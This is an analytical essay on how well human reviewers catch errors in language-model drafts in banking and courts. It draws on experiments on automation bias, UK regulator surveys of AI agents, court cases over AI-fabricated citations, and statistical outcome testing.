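A bank that cannot see how its language model produces a letter can still have an employee review every letter before it is sent. Whether this protects customers depends on how many incorrect letters the reviewer stops and how many correct ones she introduces errors into. Researchers have measured both effects, but more often with scoring tools than with language models.

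### When review pays

Suppose a bank's model drafts 1,000 decisions a day, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers catch 12 of the 20, but they also overturn about 1% of the 980 correct drafts, which creates about 10 new errors. That leaves about 18 errors, 8 missed and 10 new. At three minutes per draft, the review takes 50 hours a day, or about 25 hours for each net error removed.

| Wrong drafts caught, out of 20 | Correct drafts spoiled | Errors left | Hours per error removed |
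|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 25 | Review adds errors |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | No gain |
| 12 | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| 16 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| 19 | 10 | 11 | 6 |

On these figures, reviewers who introduce errors into 10 good drafts must correct 10 of the 20 wrong ones to break even. Reducing the number of good drafts they spoil may help more than catching more errors. Catching 12 wrong drafts and spoiling 5 good ones leaves 13 errors, compared with 14 if they catch 16 and spoil 10.

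Review helps far more when the model makes many errors. If 200 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong, the same reviewers catch 120 and introduce errors into 8 correct ones, and each error removed takes about 27 minutes of review. If the model makes fewer than about 16 errors per 1,000 drafts, these reviewers add more errors than they remove.

The count gives every error the same weight, although some usually do more harm than others. If reviewers mostly correct wrongful refusals, and the errors they introduce are mostly small overpayments, then 18 errors may do much less harm than the original 20.

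### Adding a person to a machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

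For a court that will keep its judges regardless, the most relevant figure is the 0.64 improvement over people working alone. A bank that could fully automate a decision needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves on the AI alone, which depended on whether people or the AI performed better separately. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

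One of the pooled studies found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

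The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular bank would do. About 85% of the results concerned choices from a fixed list. When the task was to produce something open-ended, such as a text or image, people and AI together scored 0.19 higher than the better of the two alone. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between these tasks and the fixed-choice ones was statistically significant. This gives some reason to be more hopeful about a judge who uses a model to help draft an opinion than about a clerk who approves the model's verdicts.

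### Lending and hiring professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, as the EU AI Act expects it to. The study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a lender or keep the money. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

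Some professionals chose without a tool. Others saw grades from one of two statistical tools, with a breakdown of how each characteristic affected the grade. The "generic" tool used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" tool ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which tool they had, and warned users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

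The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the generic one. Without a tool, they somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair tool, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic one. The generic tool also biased their choices against Italians. The professionals had a label and a warning, which is about as much help as many real reviewers get, but the tool's bias still affected their choices.

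Participants often overrode the tools, so blind obedience does not explain this result. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that participants picked the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time even when the overall grades were two points apart. Most would have earned more by always following the tool. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and found that people overrode the tools partly to suit their own preferences about applicants. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that a bank's reviewers are a safeguard. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

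The tools were random forests, a conventional machine learning method, and produced grades rather than prose. The task was a game with small payments. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how bias passes through a reviewer than of how often a loan officer would catch a mistake in a letter.

### Reviewers of language-model output

In newer experiments, people receive something closer to a model's draft. The experiment most favourable to human review is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), conducted with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt cases in which the defendant never responds. Court staff must check the creditor's papers in these cases against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers had 66 law students check seven requirements in up to twelve cases each, either unaided or with a language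 model's recommendation and quotations from the file.

Students who used the model were an average of 5.3 percentage points more accurate across the requirements than unaided students, and 26% faster. They caught most of the model's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. On most requirements they slightly outperformed the model alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

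The same experiment shows why spoiled drafts matter. Of 204 reviews, 11 involved a defect serious enough to block judgment. Unaided students rejected about 8 of those 11 and about 35 of the 193 sound cases. With the model, they rejected about 9 of the defective cases and about 17 of the sound ones. Nearly all the benefit came from fewer wrongful rejections, and even the assisted students rejected more sound cases than defective ones.

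Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations that help people apply for food benefits. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult questions about eligibility, some of them with suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%. Unaided caseworkers got 49% right. Those with the least accurate chatbots got 57%, and those with the most accurate got 76%.

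The chatbot helped caseworkers, but even with a nearly perfect one, they lost about 20 points of accuracy by rejecting correct suggestions. They also accepted wrong ones. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds compared with no suggestion.

Reviewers' opinions of a system can be a poor guide to its value. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave unemployment adjudicators in Colorado a model that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The adjudicators could edit, delete or add questions. They rated the system highly, and their questions were better than those in the agency's old records. But adjudicators in a control group without the model did just as well and worked just as fast. Perhaps everyone worked more carefully because they were in a trial. If the agency had only compared the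 new questions with the old ones, it would have credited the model with the whole improvement.

Trials of AI as a drafting aid tend to show better results. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* describes a trial in which two AI tools improved students' legal work and raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks. Clio sells legal software, so it has an incentive to select favourable results, and the trial measured the finished work, not how many of the tools' errors the students noticed. Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* acknowledges that checking AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, or has produced worse results, particularly for highly skilled lawyers. It says newer evidence is becoming more favourable to AI.

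### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias seems to be largely a problem of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed it to how people divide their attention when a machine shares the work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known recent demonstration, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI scoring tool. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

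Fluent text could make this worse, because it sounds confident and supplies reasons to agree. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Text also gives reviewers specific statements to check, unlike a bare category, so it could instead help them catch errors. The newer results are not reassuring. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 85% of a chatbot's correct answers and 59% of its wrong ones, on questions where the right answer was fairly clear.

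Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Studies of experts doing something like their real jobs found much weaker effects or none. A loan officer who knows her products may therefore catch more errors than the worst results suggest, at least if the bank gives her enough time.

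Anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a given figure or answer, can occur even if the reviewer doesn't trust the machine. *Man and machine* (2026) lists several experiments that found anchoring in professional judges. In one by Englich and colleagues (2006), legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter, and those who rolled a higher number proposed longer sentences. A draft that recommends eight months, or refusal, is a much more persuasive starting point than a die. But anchoring isn't inevitable. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with the notes of doctors who had not, and found no sign that doctors were copying the assessment.

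Fatigue and volume reduce the attention available for each file. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more after the first half hour. Volume can reduce attention even before reviewers get tired. Staff attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case, or under 20 seconds per requirement, while the law students took about 49 seconds per requirement without the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. A bank creates such extra work if it lets reviewers approve a draft with one click but requires a written justification to reject it.

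Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, as if they were screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A bank reviewer who reads 160 drafts a day, of which 2% are wrong, sees about three errors a day and may come to expect none. In Los Angeles, the court rejected none of a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, although Worledge and colleagues found major defects in 6. The rarity of defects may have contributed, but time pressure could also explain the result.

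Even an alert reviewer cannot catch an error if she sees only the draft. In a worked example in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a language model wrote up a credit model's risk factors for a lender. The write-up listed the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as raising the risk, when all three had lowered it, and omitted the size of the loan, which was the main factor. It read well, and only someone with the original figures could have noticed the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output gets harder to check.

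Finally, the reviewer may be worse at the task than the system. On the hardest benefits questions, unaided caseworkers got 22% right, and those with a chatbot that was always right still got only 65%. They apparently could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Training might narrow the gap, but on some tasks current models already outperform many of the people who would review them. In those cases, Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer who can overrule the model on any point will, on average, make decisions worse. The reviewer may still be useful for facts the model was not given, such as what a customer said on the phone.

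### When an explanation helps

One of the original purposes of explanations was to let people spot mistakes in decisions about themselves. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether explanations do this in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), which asked 8,860 British adults to accept or challenge each of five credit decisions. Three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm had used a false record of debt collection. In another, it had used only debt collection and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it had left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

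Each participant saw the applicant's profile and one of four explanations. The simplest listed the data available to the algorithm. The second showed which factors the algorithm had used and how much each counted. The third combined this with details about the data, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

| Share of participants | Available data | Factors used | Factors and data | Factors, data and rule |
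|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the false record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the missing factors | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Explaining the algorithm's logic made participants slightly better at catching the false record, which they could check against the profile. It also made them more confident and considerably worse at noticing that the logic was bad. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether it was sensible.

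Every group received some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that a refused customer is better off without one. The researchers also used their own simplified model of who would miss a payment to define the two errors of logic, and a cautious lender might defend refusing someone with a record of debt collection whatever her income. Still, the experiment suggests that an explanation serves the purposes in *Fischl* unevenly, because it can help an applicant correct a wrong record but may make her less likely to question an unfair rule.

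Research on written explanations often measures whether people like and trust them, rather than whether they help people catch errors. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), underwriters and consumers preferred a specially trained model's credit explanations to those of an untuned one, partly because they were clearer and inspired more trust. Greater trust is useful only if it rises when the decisions are right and falls when they are wrong. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes an assistant whose plausible explanations led people to trust wrong predictions, and finds little convincing evidence that such narratives help people detect errors. It proposes using the language model as a devil's advocate that questions the explanation.

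Explanations seem to help more when they point to something the reader can check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of assistance for people checking factual claims. Showing only the evidence the AI had found raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's judgment was right, and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Other kinds of assistance raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. The quotations in the Los Angeles experiment worked similarly, since a student could open the page and check the date of the last payment.

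An explanation can also direct attention to a particular fault. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. This is compatible with the British result, because participants there were told how the rule worked but not whether it was fair.

### Designs that improve review

Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's draft cannot anchor on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think, including one in which they answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it, and participants liked them less. They also take more time. If an unaided decision takes 15 minutes, reviewing 1,000 files a day takes 250 hours instead of 50, so deciding first is realistic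 only for a small share of cases.

Independent judgments also help because people and models tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either people or AI alone. This is probably the best evidence against concluding from Vaccaro and colleagues' average that people should leave decisions to AI. But it supports combining independent opinions, and a reviewer who has already read the model's answer no longer has one.

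Planting errors in the material people review makes them encounter errors more often. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags for this reason. In a 2007 follow-up to the luggage experiment, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. Nobody seems to have tested this properly on reviewers of refusal letters, so we can only guess that it would help them.

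The bank could at least measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the day's drafts. If it plants 30 and reviewers catch 18, it can estimate their catch rate at 60%, with a plausible range of about 42% to 75%. The extra reading takes 90 minutes. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, or the bank will only measure how well its staff spot obvious fakes.

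Selective referral sends people only the cases the model is least certain about, as *Human-AI Complementarity* did. Suppose the 200 least certain of the bank's 1,000 drafts include 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The same reviewers catch 9 of the 15 and introduce errors into about 2 correct drafts. That leaves 13 errors across all 1,000 drafts after 10 hours of work, compared with 18 after 50 hours spent reviewing every draft. Errors are also more common among the referred drafts, at 7.5% instead of 2%, so reviewers may catch a larger share of them.

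Reviewers may also catch fewer errors, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Where the AI was wrong, unaided people answered only 19% of the questions correctly. Showing them the AI's two best answers raised this to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the bank's reviewers catch only 30% of the wrong drafts referred to them, about 17 errors remain, which is still no worse than full review and takes a fifth of the time.

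Referral depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 referred drafts will contain about 4 errors, and reviewing them will achieve almost nothing. Even when referral works as planned, five wrong drafts are sent without review because the model was confident about them, and the bank will find those only through a random sample or a complaint.

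## Reports from systems in use: surveys, supervisory reviews and court cases

Researchers choose the tasks in their experiments and plant many of the errors. The main evidence on the everyday use of generative systems in banks and courts comes from firms' reports about themselves, observations by supervisors and journalists, and court rulings about mistakes that somebody noticed.

### British firms and their agents

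The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth AI survey the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. It received responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), only 105 of them completed the full version, which included the questions about AI agents.

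Among those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement.

People do not approve everything that agents outside that 2% do. At 46% of firms, agents could carry out actions within predefined rules. At 22%, agents needed a person's approval for certain actions, and so presumably not for others. For example, a bank's rule might let an agent waive any late fee under £25 for a customer who has had no other waiver that year. Nobody approves the individual waiver, so there is no human in the loop. The bank may not need one, since a wrong waiver costs it less than £25.

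The 80% figure probably overstates how many firms let software act. The same share reported using agents for decision support, which can mean searching documents and drafting a recommendation for an employee.

Few firms used agents to deal with customers. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. DIGIT reports that 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, which would rise to 34% if firms carried out their plans. Even counting those plans, no more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. An agent that lowers a customer's card limit by itself is probably the hardest case for both duties, but such agents still seem to be rare in Britain.

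These percentages count firms of every size equally, so a use that few firms report can still affect many people. One large bank that automates its letters may write to more customers than fifty small lenders combined. Wraight (2026) notes in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer.

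The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered 118 firms two years earlier. The regulators caution against comparing the surveys directly, because the respondents and the scope differ. The units and the wording of some answers differ too:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196, of which 105 in full |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Generative AI | 17% of AI uses (foundation models) | 56% of AI systems |
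| Share supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of systems that firms rated highly material | 35% | 53% |
| Full or broad autonomy | 2% of AI uses | 2% of firms that answered in full |
| Firms' knowledge of their AI | 34% "complete", 46% "partial" | "Deep" at 77% for their own systems, 24% for third-party systems |

The 2024 and 2026 figures for autonomy are both 2%, but this is a coincidence, because the first is a share of AI uses and the second is a share of firms. A bank with 50 uses of AI, one of them fully autonomous, adds one autonomous use out of 50 to the 2024 count. In the 2026 count, a bank with a single broadly autonomous agent is included in the 2%. Autonomy could therefore have grown a lot or hardly at all between the two counts.

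In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of firms using AI said they applied some explainability method. Feature importance, a general ranking of inputs, was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. These methods suited the models then in use, since gradient boosting accounted for 32% of AI uses and transformers, the type behind language models, for only 10%. A firm that used SHAP on its credit model could truthfully report using an explainability method even if it had nothing comparable for a system that drafts letters. Now that generative systems make up more than half of AI uses, a similarly high percentage would be less reassuring.

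Naming an accountable person also does not settle who answers for a system. In 2024, 84% of firms using AI had somebody accountable for their overall approach to it. But when the Bank of England asked who was accountable for particular uses and their outputs, 72% named executive leadership, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business staff who used the system. Most firms named three or more people or bodies. Sharing the work is sensible, but when a customer or supervisor wants one person to answer for a wrong decision, each of those named may be able to blame the others.

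### Systems from outside vendors

Only 24% of respondents to the 2026 survey reported deep knowledge of the third-party AI systems they used, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Wraight adds that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. The 24% figure is more believable than the 77% figure because firms have a reason to look competent when a regulator asks how well they understand their systems.

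The two answers about third-party systems, 24% and 81%, add up to 105%. If they come from the same firms, at least 5% of respondents both knew a vendor's system deeply and relied on the vendor's assurances, which is reasonable. Firms with assurances and little else are the concern, and they appear to be the majority.

A contract can help with some of the legal difficulties. For example, a vendor can promise to announce a new model version 30 days ahead, so that the bank can repeat its tests before June's letters go out. The vendor can also promise to keep records and admit auditors. But a contract can't establish why a model recommended refusing a particular applicant, because the vendor usually doesn't know either.

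Firms seem aware of the problem. Wraight reports that 54% of firms had trouble applying model risk management principles to vendors' models, the most common governance difficulty in the survey, and that 34% called limited transparency a major constraint on adopting third-party AI. Firms have still adopted it, including for their more important systems, though they rated only about 7% of all systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16%.

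Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle are now "critical third parties" in Britain, and regulators were due to begin supervising them directly on 13 July 2026. The regime is meant to keep services running. Even if a supplier never has an outage, a bank using it may still be unable to explain a refusal, and the bank remains responsible for its own checks on the supplier.

Far more firms have written AI policies than check how their systems perform. In the full survey, 94% of firms had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring of their systems, and around half reviewed them periodically. This may be the most worrying result for customers, because a bank that cannot explain its language model could still track how often the model gets decisions wrong, and many firms apparently do neither. Some of these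 firms may use AI only for internal searches and meeting notes, where monitoring matters less.

### What firms told the Bank of England

The Bank of England learned more about the reasons for such answers at three roundtables in late 2025 and published a summary in February 2026. One roundtable was for global banks, one for challenger banks and larger banks focused on Britain, and one for insurers. Participants spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them.

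Several participants doubted that their traditional way of validating models would still work as generative and agentic systems spread. That approach relied on understanding how a model turned inputs into outputs, which in the Bank of England's summary "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex models. The participants also thought AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and they wanted risk managers to focus more on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems could do.

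These firms would save money if supervisors expected less validation, so their opinion of what is tenable is limited evidence by itself. But it agrees with the experiments on written reasoning and on attribution methods, whose designers had no such interest. The participants also supported the existing British regulatory framework, and several praised its supervisory statement on model risk management as pragmatic. That statement sets out principles, but the participants objected to the routine their own validators had built on such principles over the years, which they found unsustainable.

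That routine is hard to change from inside a bank. According to the Bank of England, risk functions remained cautious about AI, partly because few of their staff had the right skills and partly because they wanted to demonstrate compliance comprehensively. A validator who approves a language model after testing it on 2,000 files has to persuade an examiner that the sample was large enough. Writing a 90-page description of the model's inputs and outputs follows the established procedure, even if the description doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do. Participants disagreed about whether the current level of caution was right.

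The roundtables do not reveal how many firms held any of these views. "Several participants" could mean four people out of forty.

### What supervisors and reporters have observed

Supervisors can ask for documents and compare them with a firm's answers. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervisory work, contacts with industry and AI testing programmes. Firms had asked for this kind of help. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) reports that the FCA has long declined to write rules specific to AI, and that firms struggled to work out how the general rules applied to new uses.

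The examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Duty lets the FCA criticise a useless explanation or a nominal review without a rule about either, because it can ask whether customers ended up worse off. The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). That fits the survey's figures on vendor assurance.

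Lawyers disagree about how much firms can learn from the examples. In the comment piece *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. The lawyers in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* draw a firmer message and expect more supervision and enforcement, after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from that number without knowing how many companies the FCA looked at and what it counted as a failing, which could range from a missing inventory entry to a wrongly refused customer.

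Some of the FCA's evidence comes from AI Live Testing, in which firms test systems in real conditions with the regulator's support. The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each. These firms applied to take part, so they are probably more careful than average.

The FCA has been more specific about human approval for cyber security. In September 2026 it published observations from several firms on frontier AI models and cyber resilience. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists the controls that the FCA associated with effective use, including limits on a model's permissions, restricted access to sensitive systems, and human approval for higher-risk actions. Requiring approval for only a few risky actions gives the reviewer more time for each one, and actions that the model has no permission to take need no review. The FCA stressed that these observations set no new expectations.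 The list is the FCA's judgement about sensible controls and includes no measurement of how many bad actions the approvers stopped.

Journalists have occasionally obtained figures on how people review large numbers of cases. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes an American health insurer whose software compared claims with a list of accepted diagnoses for each procedure and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine tests and that the reporting was misleading.

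The Cigna figures show how little an approval step can involve, although they describe one insurer, whose software was not a language model. Doctors with the authority to reverse the refusals approved every one, so on paper each claim had a human in the loop. The company could have truthfully answered in a survey that people made the decisions.

### False citations

Court cases give more detail about individual failures than surveys do, because a judge can order people to explain who checked what. Most of the cases concern citations to judgments that a language model invented.

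In *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court in London considered two such failures together. In the first, the barrister for a homeless man bringing a claim against the London borough of Haringey cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to write the document containing the citations. The court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included false citations.

A solicitor and a paralegal at a law centre had instructed the barrister and could have checked her work. They relied on barristers for specialist knowledge, and it had not occurred to them that one would cite imaginary cases. Haringey's lawyers discovered the problem when they couldn't find the cases and asked for copies. The law centre initially dismissed the request, saying the errors were minor. Its solicitor has since told colleagues to check every citation from barristers.

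The other failure in *Ayinde* came from an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank. Of 45 citations in the documents, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The client had done the legal research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor, reversing their usual roles, relied on it and put it before the court without verifying it.

The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also said that the professions' existing guidance on AI was not enough on its own. Heads of chambers and managing partners would have to take practical measures to ensure that lawyers followed it, and in future cases the court would ask whether they had. This moves some of the responsibility from the person who signs to the people who organise the work, which is roughly in line with Elish's argument about blame.

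Having more people handle AI output does not guarantee that anyone checks it. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance dispute in California, a lawyer used several AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who worked it into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about 9 of the 27 were wrong in some way. The former judge handling that part of the dispute wrote that the authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked them up. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

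In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, the firm defending the state's former prisons chief required its lawyers to get approval before using AI for legal research. A partner ignored this policy and used ChatGPT to add citations to a colleague's draft. The colleague had no reason to think the additions came from a language model and did not check them. The senior partner whose name was also on the filing did not check them either. The prisoner's lawyers found that the citations were false. The judge thought fines were not deterring anyone, so she removed all three lawyers from the case and publicly reprimanded them.

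Automation bias explains only part of this. The colleague in Alabama and the law centre's staff trusted a person and did not know that a machine had been involved. Each had a sensible reason to assume that someone competent had already checked the work. If a bank has an analyst, a team leader and a compliance officer approve the same letter, each could easily make the same assumption.

### Court orders that nobody had finished checking

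Judges have issued rulings with similar errors. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew a ruling after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. The judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October.

Judge Neals refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. His opinion attributed quotations to judgments that did not contain them and misstated the outcomes of some cases. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, although the judge's chambers prohibited it. The prohibition had only been oral, and Judge Neals has since put it in writing.

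Judge Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools, in an order that named plaintiffs who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. His chambers normally put drafts through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but this one went onto the court's public record before that review. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach printed copies of the cases cited.

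Both chambers had a review procedure but issued their rulings without completing it. These episodes show that a court can release a judge's decision before completing the review on which its authority depends. They are not evidence that careful judicial review misses a language model's errors. A software lock that blocks publication of an order until a second clerk has signed off on it would address incomplete review more directly than a better explanation from the model.

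A Georgia case suggests that a judge's signature can also lend authority to somebody else's mistake. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, as is common in American state courts. The order relied on two cases that did not exist. The wife's appeal exposed this, and the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges suspected that the lawyer had used AI, but were not certain. Either way, the reasoned order that the wife received from a human judge rested on fictitious cases.

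In nearly all of these cases, an opponent or a court found the errors. Opposing lawyers have a copy of the document, the training to read it and a strong interest in proving it wrong. A customer who is refused a credit card also has an interest in finding mistakes, but she lacks the training, doesn't see the file that the bank's reviewer saw and is unlikely to hire a lawyer. Courts are therefore relatively good at catching a language model's mistakes, and comparable mistakes by a lender might go unnoticed for much longer.

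False citations are also unusually easy to check. A reviewer can search for a case by name in a minute or two to see whether it exists, so Judge Wingate's requirement to print every case is likely to work. A bank could similarly require its system to link each late payment or salary figure in a refusal letter to a page in the file. But no page in the file can confirm that irregular income led the model to refuse, since that is a claim about the model.

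### How common such failures are

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-fabricated material. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025, and courts have continued to issue such decisions. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had decided *Fischl*, fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations in a case against Experian, a credit bureau.

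Charlotin's count is probably the best available, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. 500 known failures would be one in 400 if there were 200,000 such filings over the period, but one in 10,000 if there were 5 million. Many entries also involve people who represented themselves, so they are little evidence of how well lawyers check AI output.

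The known court cases don't include invented citations that a lawyer finds and deletes before filing, which are successes for human review, or those that get past both sides and the judge. An increase in the count may mean that people are making more errors, that more people are using AI, or that opponents have learned to look for invented citations. The count is least informative about the errors that are hardest to catch, because courts are better at noticing a case that doesn't exist than a real one that a model has summarised slightly wrongly.

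## Proposals to replace explanations of the model

Regulators, researchers and firms have proposed several substitutes for explaining the model, most of which serve supervisors better than customers. A bank that cannot find out why its language model refused an applicant may still be able to measure how often the model refuses people wrongly. It could also restrict the model to uses where errors do little harm, or have the model read the documents and leave the decision to a written rule.

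### Testing results instead of reasons

In outcome testing, a bank draws a random sample of files, runs the system on each one, and compares the results with reference answers, which are decisions it has good grounds to believe are correct. Suppose it samples 299 files and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 299 correct decisions in a row would be

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495, or just under 5%.

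The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. With 298 files, it would just miss that standard. To make the same claim while allowing for one error, it needs 473 files. It also has to set the number of files in advance, because a bank that keeps adding files until the results look good may well pass a bad system.

Testing takes much less time than approving every draft. If a reference answer takes 15 minutes, 299 of them take about 75 hours in total, whereas reviewing 1,000 drafts a day at three minutes each takes 50 hours every day. But the result applies only to the kind of file the bank sampled, so a test on salaried employees doesn't support any claim about freelancers.

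The bank has to sample small groups separately. If 8% of applicants are over 65, a random sample of 299 contains about 24 of them. Even if all 24 decisions are correct, the bank can only conclude that the error rate for that group is below about 12%. To support the 1% claim for older applicants, it has to test 299 of them. It also needs a separate sample of refusals if most applicants are approved. In the United States, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race except for home loans, so a lender checking other products would have to estimate applicants' race.

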